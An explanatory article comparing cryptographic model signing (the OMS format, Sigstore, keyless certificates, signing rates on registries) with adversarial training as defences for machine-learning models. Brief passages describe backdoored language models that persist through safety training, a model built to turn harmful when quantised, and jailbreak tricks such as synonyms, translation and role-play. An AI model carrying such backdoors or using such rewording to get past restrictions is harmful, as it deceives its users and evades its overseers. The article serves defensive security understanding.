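# Model signing and adversarial training: what each protects in a machine learning model

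## Tampering, evasion and what a defence can promise

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files, so that a user can check who published them and whether anyone has changed them since. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs crafted to fool it, so that such inputs fool it less often. The two techniques have almost nothing in common, although engineers class both as AI security and both protect what is called integrity.

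A model is stored as a set of files, called the model artefact, and runs as a function once a program loads them. The files include the weights (millions or billions of numbers set during training), a configuration file and sometimes code. A language model also has a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and templates that lay out a conversation. If θ is the weights and x is an input, such as a photograph or a question, the model returns an output f(x; θ), such as a label or an answer. An attacker who wants a wrong output can alter either θ or x.

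A neural network, the usual kind of model today, gets its weights from gradient descent. The training program starts with random weights θ and scores the network's errors on a batch of examples with a loss function L. It then computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the step size. The program repeats the scoring and the update over many batches.

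An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input by holding the weights fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and nudging x in the direction that increases the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that two research groups discovered this independently in 2013. The March 2025 edition is the latest final version and supplies most of the field's vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions through software tools, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

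### Tampering, evasion and their neighbours

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's files, or their replacement, between publisher and user. Vassilev and colleagues do not define the word in their glossary, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. Their nearest term is model poisoning, which is broader because it covers any attack that works through control of the model's parameters, including one by a supplier who deliberately builds a bad model. Tampering happens only after the publisher has finished the model and without its authorisation, so a publisher who ruins its own model is not tampering.

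Evasion means crafting an input that makes an unmodified model err. The crafted input is called an adversarial example. In the textbook case, the alteration is too slight for a person to notice, but the definition doesn't require this, and some of the earliest demonstrations, in 2004, involved emails that got past simple spam filters. The attack leaves the weights bit for bit identical to those the publisher released.

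Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still in training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe one cheap way to do this. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new content there before anyone downloads it. The best-known example of poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which kept learning from the people who talked to it. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

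A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The first published backdoor attack of this kind, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Poisoning can plant a backdoor or change a model in other ways, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. A dishonest maker can also train a backdoor in deliberately, and a tamperer can add one by swapping the weights. Backdoors resemble evasion because the attacker needs a special input when the model is used, but an adversarial example exploits a weakness that nobody planted.

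In model theft, which the taxonomy lists as model extraction, a thief sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a copy that behaves much the same. This leaves the original files and function unchanged, so neither signing nor adversarial training protects against it. However, a thief who has the weights can prepare much better evasion attacks.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

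A threat model describes what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Without one, "secure" and "robust" have no definite meaning. In most of what follows, the attacker wants a wrong or forbidden output, so the threat models differ mainly in what the attacker knows and can change.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can change. For predictive models, which classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by capabilities that include control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at the time of use. An intruder on a download server can change the model's parameters, while someone who puts tape on a traffic sign controls one patch of one input. For evasion, the threat model usually also limits how much the attacker may change the input. This limit, called the perturbation budget ε, is measured in a stated norm, such as the largest change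 to any single pixel.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and transfer them to the real target. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that such transfers become easier when a developer has built on an open-source parent model and the attacker knows which one. If the publisher offers the weights for download, any attacker can gain white-box access.

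Many attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients. White-box analysis tests a model against the worst case and is a poor guide to what the average fraudster does.

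Cryptographers designing a signature scheme assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the signed files and everything else except the secret signing key. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not weaken the signature on them, but it does let an attacker use the strongest evasion attacks.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or a hundred gigabytes of weights. The same file always produces the same digest, and flipping a single bit of the file produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one. Some files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests. Security depends on how hard it is to find two such files. For SHA-256, the best known general method needs about 2^128 trials,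 far beyond any existing computer.

A user who knows the right digest can download the file from anywhere, recompute the digest and compare the two. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check for training data gathered from the web. The check does not protect the user if the digest comes from the same server as the file, because an attacker who replaces the file can replace the digest too.

Public-key signatures remove most of that trouble. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A signing algorithm uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and a verification algorithm uses the public key to check the signature against the message and accept or reject it. Nobody knows a feasible way to forge a signature on a new message without the private key. The user needs to get only the public key from a trustworthy source,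 and can then use it to check every later release signed with the same private key.

To sign a model, the publisher hashes each file, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for doing this. If an attacker then alters one weight, the digest of that file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, its signature is no longer valid. If the attacker signs the new manifest with their own key, verification with the publisher's public key fails. To pass verification, the attacker would have to break the cryptography, obtain the private key, or mislead the user about whose public key to trust.

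### Three strengths of promise

Signing therefore offers a guarantee that holds unless a stated cryptographic assumption fails, provided that the private key stays private and the user has the right public key. The assumption is explicit, and a great many people have tried to refute it. Signatures withstand only attackers with feasible amounts of computing power, and a large enough quantum computer would break the RSA and elliptic-curve schemes now in wide use. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar contrast between cryptography and machine learning, but they describe modern cryptography as often secure "in an information-theoretic sense". That term means security against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which signatures do not provide.

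A defence can also offer certified robustness, which is a proof that no change δ to an input x will alter the model's prediction if δ is no larger than a budget ε, so that f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ). Some methods prove this only up to a small stated probability of error. One is randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction under random noise. The proof covers only one input and one budget, and the prediction it certifies as unchanging may still be wrong. Such proofs are also hard to obtain, since randomised smoothing typically certifies only some of the inputs in a test set and exact verification scales badly to large networks.

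Ordinary adversarial training comes with neither. It offers an estimate from the attacks tried so far, usually as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack within the budget. If an attack leaves 550 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. A second attack may make the model misclassify some of the 550, which would show that the true figure is below 55%, but no attack can show that it is higher. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy on those images against the best possible attacker.

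How far to trust such a bound depends on who has tried to lower it. The field's record is poor. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and co-workers later circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Adversarial training has fared better. The taxonomy lists it, with randomised smoothing and formal verification, as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. An estimate that has survived years of determined attack is decent evidence, but a new attack could still overturn it.

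The NCSC wrote in 2022 that it would never be possible to assure complete security against adversaries. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

Signing gives a strong but narrow guarantee about which bytes the holder of a key approved. Most users care more about how the model behaves, which adversarial training addresses with a weaker guarantee. The two defences should therefore not be ranked by the strength of their guarantees alone.

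### Six cases

The following cases, some documented and some hypothetical, put pressure on these distinctions in different places.

1. A weight file swapped on a mirror. A mirror is a server that hosts copies of files so that the publisher's own site need not serve every download. An intruder breaks into one mirror and replaces a model's weight file with another of the same name and size. The publisher's site, accounts and keys are untouched.

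2. A publisher's account taken over. An attacker steals the login of an employee who releases models for a well-known laboratory, and uploads an altered model through the usual channel and under the laboratory's name. Whether the login also lets the attacker sign depends on how the laboratory has arranged its signing.

3. A backdoored model signed by its own maker. A company trains a backdoor into a model, signs the files with its own genuine key and offers them to the public. Nobody alters a byte on the way to the user. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors of this sort persisted after users had trained the model further for their own purposes, and even after additional safety training.

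4. A 4-bit copy made by a third party. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for instance 4 in place of 32, so that it runs on smaller hardware. A volunteer quantises a popular model and uploads the result under their own name. The new weight file differs from the original throughout, as it must. The volunteer may be perfectly honest, and there may be a problem even so: researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears benign at full precision and becomes harmful when a user applies a widely used quantisation method.

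5. A sticker on a road sign. Researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them. A human driver would still recognise the sign. The stickers had to work under varying physical conditions, and they change a small part of the image a great deal, where the textbook adversarial example changes every pixel very slightly.

6. A reworded harmful request to a chatbot. A chatbot refuses a request, so the user writes "pilfer" for "steal", translates the text into a less common language, or wraps it in a role-play, and the chatbot complies. This is a jailbreak, an attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. It fits the definition of evasion, since only the input has changed, but Vassilev and colleagues class it separately, as an attack by the system's own user with misuse as its aim. There is also no obvious ε for it: two phrasings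 can share hardly a word and ask for exactly the same thing.

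## How a model is signed and checked

A set of files has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or added anything since a particular party approved it. Even a badly trained or malicious model has integrity if its files are still the ones its publisher approved.

A signature is different from a checksum, encryption or a watermark, although people often confuse them. A checksum is a published digest that is not signed with a private key, so an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the checksum too.

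Encryption hides the content of a file from anyone without the key. A publisher who offers a model for public download wants everyone to be able to read the files, so the publisher signs them but doesn't encrypt them. Encryption also doesn't always reveal changes. With some ciphers, an attacker without the key can flip a bit of the decrypted file by flipping the same bit of the encrypted file. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts a download and detects changes made on the way. But Sharif points out in a draft specification for AI models that TLS doesn't protect the file after the connection ends. TLS also doesn't detect whether an intruder swapped the file on the server before the download.

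A watermark is a pattern that a model's owner plants in the weights or outputs to recognise the model later. The owner wants the pattern to survive if a thief retrains or compresses the model, whereas a signature must no longer verify after even the smallest change. A watermark can therefore help show that someone copied a model, but not that the files are unaltered.

### The OMS format

The model-signing project began with a 2023 proposal from Google. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes it as a plan to apply two existing tools to machine learning: Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, and SLSA, a set of rules for recording how software was built. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the idea with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the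 first stable version of the software library in April 2025.

In June of that year, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standalone standard, so that other programs could make and check the same signatures. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library's latest version as of May 2026, came out on 10 October 2025. It is listed as alpha software, although the developers promise a stable programming interface.

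When a publisher signs a model, the library goes through six steps.

1. List the files. The program lists every file in the model's directory. By default it skips files that belong to git, a version-control system, along with any paths the publisher tells it to ignore, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, a page of the library's documentation. If the program meets a symbolic link, which is a file that only points to another location, it stops with an error unless the publisher has allowed such links.

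2. Hash each file. The default algorithm is SHA-256, and the library also supports two others, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. The program normally reads one megabyte at a time, so even a computer with little memory can hash a very large file.

3. Build the manifest. The program pairs each file's path with its digest. For files F₁ to Fₙ with paths p₁ to pₙ and a hash function H, the manifest is M = {(p₁, H(F₁)), …, (pₙ, H(Fₙ))}. Because the paths are part of the manifest, an attacker can't swap the names of two files without changing it.

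4. Wrap the manifest in an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software. A statement has a subject, the thing the claim is about, and a predicate, the claim itself. ralphbean, in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal to the project, gives the subject as a single root hash for the whole model. The program computes this hash from the digests of all the files, and puts the full list of files in the predicate. The project's README describes a different layout, with the files listed as subjects, but the signature covers the whole statement either way.

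5. Sign the statement in an envelope. The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The program first joins the statement to a label for its type and to the lengths of both, and then signs the resulting string. Signing the label prevents an attacker from passing the signed text off as another kind of document. The usual signature algorithm is ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves. The envelope holds the statement and the signature together.

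6. Store a Sigstore bundle. The program puts the envelope in a further wrapper, the bundle, along with material for checking the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. It then saves the bundle as a separate file, by default under the name model.sig. Engineers call this a detached signature. The model's own files stay as they were, and programs that know nothing about signing can still load them.

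### How verification works

To check the model, a user gives the verifier the downloaded directory, the signature file and the publisher's public key. If the publisher signed with a login identity (keyless signing), the user gives that identity instead of the key. The verifier opens the signature file, rebuilds the string that the publisher signed, and checks the signature on it. If the signature is invalid, the verifier rejects the model and ignores the manifest.

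If the signature is valid, the verifier takes the signed manifest out of the envelope and makes a new manifest from the files on the user's disk. It can read the publisher's hashing settings from the bundle, so the user doesn't have to supply them. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library's main reference page, the verifier finally compares the two manifests. Any difference means the model has lost its integrity.

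To check an ECDSA signature, the verifier puts the digest, the signature and the public key into an equation and accepts the signature if the equation holds, without decrypting anything. *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a guide from the software company Red Hat, instead describes verification with an ordinary key as decrypting the signature and comparing the digest inside. This common explanation roughly fits RSA, an older signature scheme, but not ECDSA.

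The user should run the check before any other program opens the model. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some file formats to hide code in a saved model. That code can run as soon as a program loads the file, so a check made afterwards may come too late.

### One signature for the whole model

Software publishers often sign each file separately. Red Hat objects that this doesn't ensure that a model's files work together as intended, because users can mix and match signed files. Suppose a publisher releases a second version of a model to fix a flaw in its conversation template. An attacker could combine the new weights with the old template, and every file would still have a valid signature. The attacker could also leave out a file without invalidating the signatures on the rest. A single signature over the manifest lets users detect both changes, because the publisher never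 signed either combination of files.

A publisher could also pack the whole model into one archive and sign its digest. This binds the files together as securely as a manifest does, but Red Hat points out that after a small edit to one configuration file, the publisher would have to sign and redistribute the whole archive. With a manifest, the publisher still needs a new signature, but users have to download only the changed file and the new bundle. The manifest also lets the verifier tell which file has changed. A hash function can read a file in small pieces, so Red Hat is mistaken in also objecting that checking a single large file means loading all of it into memory.

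The strict manifest causes trouble when someone has a good reason to add a file. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean lists signed records that may accompany a model, such as an account of how its maker built it or an inventory of its components. If a company adds such a record to the directory after the publisher has signed, the verifier counts it as an unexpected file.

The publisher can get around this by excluding certain paths when signing. Since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signature includes a list of the excluded files, and the verifier can skip them automatically. The user can also exclude paths, or turn on the "--ignore_unsigned_files" option, which makes the verifier ignore every file that isn't in the manifest.

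Both methods weaken the check. An attacker can change an excluded file without being detected, which is harmless only if the file has no effect on the model or its users. Even a README can do damage if the attacker adds instructions to install a malicious program. The option to ignore unsigned files is riskier, because the attacker can choose the name and content of the new file. If the program that loads the model also loads any code it finds in the directory, the attacker's code may run even though verification succeeded.

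### An example with four files

Suppose a publisher signs a small model with four files: model.safetensors (the weights), config.json, tokenizer.json and chat_template.jinja. The manifest has one entry for each file. The digests in the table are invented and shortened to their first four characters.

| What happens to the files | Signed manifest | Fresh manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Four entries | The same four entries | Accepted |
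| One byte of the weights changes | model.safetensors: 7c09 | model.safetensors: d41e | Rejected, because one digest differs |
| Someone adds helper.py | Four entries | Five entries | Rejected, because of an extra file |
| Someone deletes config.json | Four entries | Three entries | Rejected, because of a missing file |

In all three cases of tampering, the publisher's signature is still valid because nobody has changed the signed manifest. The verifier finds the problem only when it compares the manifests, so its error message can be misleading. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite language models and then deleted config.json, the verifier reported "Signature mismatch", though the signature was valid. Since version 1.1.0, the error has also included details of the cause.

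With "--ignore_unsigned_files" turned on, the verifier would accept the directory containing helper.py. It would still reject the changed weights and the missing configuration.

If the attacker also replaced 7c09 with d41e in the signed manifest, the verifier would reject the model earlier, when it checks the signature.

A verifier can reject a model that nobody has attacked, for example when the download is incomplete. In its instructions for checking a signed model, IBM tells users to first make sure they have fetched the weight files with git-lfs, an add-on to git for large files. Without it, a user may have only small text files that stand in for the weights, and the verifier would correctly report a mismatch.

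### Hashing very large models

Hashing is the slowest part of both signing and verification, because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi hashed GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of about 8.6 gigabytes, on an ordinary processor. This took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest rate, about 330 megabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes.

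The delay comes partly from SHA-256, which processes a file block by block. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores can't speed up the hashing of a single file. The OMS library can cut large files into shards, by default of one gigabyte, and hash the shards in parallel, though this makes the manifest longer. It also lets the publisher choose BLAKE3, which divides the work among processor cores without sharding.

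Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run anyway. A GPU can carry out thousands of small calculations at once, so Sentry uses hash constructions that split into independent parts, such as the Merkle tree. To build the tree, Sentry cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block separately. It then joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so the tree needs only about twenty rounds of pairing.

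A model's layers are usually scattered across the GPU's memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory is simple but doubles the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately gives every layer its own digest, which helps if someone later retrains only a few of them, but it was usually the slowest method. The best method leaves the layers in place and finds each block through a table of addresses. For GPT2-XL, this needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

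With the layers in place, the Merkle tree was 11 to 269 times as fast in most settings as the baseline, which ran on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, an algorithm that the OMS library doesn't offer. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the OMS default, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across all three methods, because modern processors have special instructions that speed up this algorithm. On a more powerful GPU, the gain for GPT2-XL with SHA-256 reached 52 times.

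The comparison probably overstates Sentry's advantage. The baseline used Python's standard hashing library, and Gan and Ghodsi report no test against BLAKE3 or against shards hashed in parallel on their processor's 64 cores. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards. A Merkle tree should suit bigger models well, but they didn't measure this.

Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the digests of the blocks together instead of hashing them in pairs. If h is the hash function and Bᵢ is block number i, the digest is the sum of all the h(i, Bᵢ), added in separate 16-bit pieces with any overflow discarded. The order of the additions doesn't matter, and when one block changes, the program only has to subtract the old term and add the new one. Each block is hashed with its number so that an attacker can't rearrange the blocks unnoticed.

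Addition makes the hash easier to attack, however. An attacker who can alter many blocks can look for a set of changes that cancel out in the sum, and known methods for doing this are far faster than searching for an ordinary collision. Lattice hashes therefore need long digests. Sentry's digest is 64 bytes, while established designs use about 2,000, so the Merkle tree is the safer choice for signing a model.

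Sentry hashes the weights as they are laid out in memory, so its digests differ from those of the files on disk. A publisher who wanted users to check a model with Sentry would have to sign Sentry's digests too.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

An attacker who wants a verifier to accept files that differ from every set the publisher signed must forge a signature or find a hash collision, leaving aside any files that the check ignores. If the publisher never signed the manifest in the bundle, the attacker has forged a signature. If the publisher did sign it, the verifier's fresh manifest must list the same paths and digests. At least one file must then differ from the file the publisher hashed but have the same digest, which is a collision.

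The argument rests on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that hash collisions are infeasible to find. The second is that the signature scheme is unforgeable, meaning that an attacker cannot produce a valid signature on a new message even after persuading the publisher to sign many messages of the attacker's choice.

A valid signature doesn't show that a release is current. An attacker can offer a complete earlier version with a known flaw, and the verifier will accept it because its signature is still valid. The user has to find out from another source which version is current.

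Cryptographic algorithms also weaken with age. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256. If model signing relied on SHA-1, a dishonest contributor could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, get the publisher to sign the harmless one, and distribute the other. An outsider would have to match the digest of a file somebody else had made, which is harder. Nobody has found a practical way to do this, even for SHA-1.

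A weakness in the signature scheme does more damage. If an attacker can work out the private key from the public one, they can sign anything in the publisher's name, and users can no longer tell old genuine signatures from new forgeries. Keys that are too short are one cause. RSA keys of 1024 bits were once standard, but NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013. When a scheme weakens, the publisher must re-sign its models with a stronger one, and users must stop accepting the old signatures, or the attacker can keep forging them.

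The OMS tools avoid short RSA keys in their main signing methods. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* lists elliptic-curve keys as a signing option, and the library requires keys kept on a hardware device to use one of the standard curves P-256, P-384 or P-521. A company that signs with certificates may still depend on RSA, since the authority that issued its certificate may use an RSA key.

SHA-256 would remain adequate against a large quantum computer, but the signature scheme would need replacing. The manifest and the envelope could stay much as they are. In 2024, NIST published standards for two signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the library lists neither. Replacing the signature scheme matters most for models that people will still download and check many years from now.

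The remaining assumptions are that the publisher keeps the private key secret, the user runs the verifier, and the software reports the result correctly. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the model each time it is used, including when someone uploads it to a model hub, puts it into an application or builds another model from it. Before version 1.0.1, a bug in the library's command-line tool made it report success even after verification had failed, so an automated system that relied on it would have accepted a tampered model.

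The user also needs the right public key. The bundle may contain a key, but an attacker who signs a tampered model can put their own key there, and the signature will match it. The library therefore has default settings for signing but none for verification, where the user must state whose signature to expect. A user who copies the key from the same web page as the model gets little more protection than a checksum would give.

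## Who signed the model, and what that says about it

When a verifier accepts a model, the user learns that somebody with a particular private key signed exactly those files. This doesn't establish that the key belongs to the company named on the download page, or that the company's model is safe to run. Users can easily assume both, but they need different evidence for each.

Users can check the signature claim, that this key signed these files, on their own computers using the cryptography described in the last section. For the identity claim, that the key belongs to this publisher, they have to rely on third parties, such as an authority that checked who requested a certificate or a login service that checked a password, because no calculation on the files can settle it. Checking the safety claim, that this publisher's model does no harm, requires testing the model, inspecting its files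 and knowing something about the publisher's record. When a company plants a backdoor in its own model and signs it, as in the third of the six cases above, the signature and identity claims are true but the safety claim is false.

Even advocates of signing sometimes confuse who signed a model with how well it works. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, concedes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but also promises that signing will make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". If anything, a signature makes such claims easier to bring, because it is evidence that the producer released the faulty files.

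### Four ways to tie a key to a name

A publisher can post a bare public key on its website. Users who copy the key can trust it as far as they trust that page. The key has no expiry date, and to replace it, the publisher must reach everyone who kept a copy.

A certificate is a signed statement that pairs a public key with a name, usually for a limited period. In a self-signed certificate, the publisher signs the statement with the matching private key. This adds no evidence that the name is correct, since anybody can make a self-signed certificate in the name of Meta. The user still has to get the certificate from a trustworthy source.

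A larger company often runs a certificate authority. It closely guards one long-lived root key and uses that key to sign certificates for the working keys that its release engineers use every day. A user installs the root certificate once. The verifier then follows the chain from the signature to the working key's certificate and then to the root, so the company can replace a working key without contacting its users.

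NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that users check the company's models in its NGC catalogue against a certificate NVIDIA publishes. Users who follow the instructions download the certificate from an NGC web address, so an intruder who controlled NGC might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful user would download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

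Keyless signing ties the signature to a login instead. The signing program uses a private key but throws it away within minutes, and users check the name of the account that logged in. OMS supports all of these methods.

### From login to log entry

Sigstore, the signing system behind the keyless option, runs a certificate authority called Fulcio and a public record of signing events called Rekor. Rekor is a transparency log, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. When a publisher signs a model this way, the following steps happen.

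1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys on the publisher's computer.

2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns a token, a short signed message naming the account that has just logged in. The standard for such tokens is OpenID Connect.

3. The program sends Fulcio the token and the new public key, with a small signature to prove that it holds the matching private key.

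4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that pairs the public key with the account name and also names the identity provider. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.

5. The program signs the statement containing the manifest and discards the private key.

6. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The program stores the proof in the bundle with the rest of the checking material.

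By the time a user downloads the model, the certificate has usually expired. The verifier still accepts it if a trusted timestamp, from the log or a separate timestamping service, shows that the signature existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The verifier also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that it names the account and identity provider the user expects.

The provider matters because two login services could each have a user called alice@example.com, and perhaps only one checked that she owns the address. Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, signs container images (packaged programs, here for running models) for Dell's customers. The command for checking those signatures specifies GitHub's token service as the provider. The expected account is an automated workflow rather than a person, and the command accepts any workflow in any repository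 under Hugging Face's name on GitHub. Anyone able to add a workflow to the least protected of those repositories could probably produce a signature that passes the check.

The log is a Merkle tree, the same construction that Sentry uses to hash models. The operator can prove that an entry belongs to a log of n entries by supplying about log₂ n digests, or roughly 30 for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could cheat by showing different logs to different people, so independent monitors compare the root digests they receive.

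### Stolen keys, hijacked accounts and lookalike names

An attacker can impersonate a publisher by stealing its signing key, taking over its login, or choosing a name that users will mistake for the publisher's.

| Method | Stolen signing key | Hijacked login | Lookalike name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The thief can sign until every user drops the key | The hijacker can't sign unless the login gives access to the key | The impostor posts their own key |
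| Self-signed certificate | The thief can sign until the certificate expires or users drop it | The hijacker can't sign unless the login gives access to the key | The impostor can even put the real publisher's name in a certificate |
| Company certificate authority | The company revokes one certificate and issues another | The hijacker can sign if the login opens the company's signing service | The impostor must persuade users to trust a different root |
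| Keyless | The key is useless after ten minutes | The hijacker gets a genuine certificate in the victim's name | The impostor gets a genuine certificate in the lookalike name |

Revoking a certificate helps only if the revocation reaches users' verifiers. The company must also decide what to do about models it signed before the theft. If the signatures have no trusted timestamp, users can't tell an old genuine signature from a new one the thief has backdated.

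CoSAI recommends short-lived certificates because long-kept keys can leak, and cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example. The example doesn't fit, because even a ten-minute certificate would not have prevented the attack. The intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software while it was being built, and the company then signed the result with its own key.

With keyless signing, the login effectively serves as the key. In the second of the six cases, an attacker steals the login of an employee who releases models. If the laboratory signs with that login, the attacker can sign as the laboratory. If the laboratory keeps its key on a separate hardware device, the attacker can upload the altered model but can't sign it, and users who require the laboratory's signature will reject it.

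No signing method protects against a lookalike name unless users specify whose signature they expect. The security company HiddenLayer found malware that steals files and browser data in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a trending Hugging Face repository disguised as an OpenAI release. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, but according to Claw Times, HiddenLayer warned that the count may have been inflated and that most of the accounts that liked the repository looked automatically generated. Its owner could have validly signed the files as Open-OSS, and verification would have failed only for users who had told the verifier to expect OpenAI's signature.

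A transparency log doesn't prevent any of this, but it can help a victim detect it. Suppose a hijacker signs a model with an employee's login. For verifiers to accept the signature, the hijacker has to leave a public entry containing the employee's account name, the time and a digest of what was signed. A laboratory that monitors the log for its own accounts can spot an entry it can't explain and warn users about that digest. If Fulcio issued a certificate to someone who had never logged in, the victim could discover that the same way.

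Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can sign one file and send it to one target, and the owner may never find out. Lookalike names are harder to catch with a log, because the impostor's entries are under a different account and the victim has to guess which names to search for. A publisher who signs with a personal email address also makes that address permanently public in the log.

### How many publishers sign

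The best comparison of signing habits is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which covers Hugging Face and three registries of ordinary software, using packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. Publishers on Hugging Face sign commits (recorded sets of changes to a repository). In 2023, 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of those signatures verified, or about one for every 6,800 commits.

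| Registry | What it hosts | Artefacts signed in 2023 | Valid share of the signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Machine learning models | 0.06% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, yet about 29% of its artefacts had no valid signature in 2023. On both Maven Central and PyPI, problems with public keys caused more than 99% of the failures. Some keys had expired or been revoked, and others weren't on any of the key servers that the researchers searched. Hardly any signatures failed because the file and the signature didn't match, so in practice signing fails mostly at confirming who signed.

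Among Maven Central artefacts whose keys had expired by the time of the study, publishers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

The researchers couldn't find out why so many signatures failed on Hugging Face, because the site doesn't publish its users' keys. They asked its engineers for access and were refused. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that checking a commit on their own computer can give a different result from the website. Hugging Face replied that it had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it. Without the key, a user has to trust the site for both the identity claim and the signature claim.

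### What makes publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues then asked what raises these rates. They couldn't assign publishers to registries at random, so they ran a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that already differ in the factor of interest. A change at one registry is a plausible cause if signing shifts only there, whereas a famous cyberattack that affects signing should raise it on several registries at once. They compared daily signing rates before and after selected events, allowing six months for an effect to appear.

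Registry policy had the clearest effect on how much people signed. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. Docker Hub made information about its images more visible in September 2019, and signing rose a few months later. The contrast between Maven Central and the other registries also suggests that policy affects signing.

Good tools improved the quality of signatures but didn't lead many people to sign. Docker Hub's signing tool checks each signature when creating it, which partly explains the perfect score for quality, but publishers there signed only 1% of their images. Attacks had no detectable effect on the signing rate. It hardly changed after intruders broke into Docker Hub in April 2019 and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, and it didn't change after the SolarWinds attack.

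On the three registries where signing was optional, publishers who had signed a package once were about 40 times more likely to sign it again. The researchers infer that getting started is the hard part. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people who care about security were more likely both to start signing and to continue.

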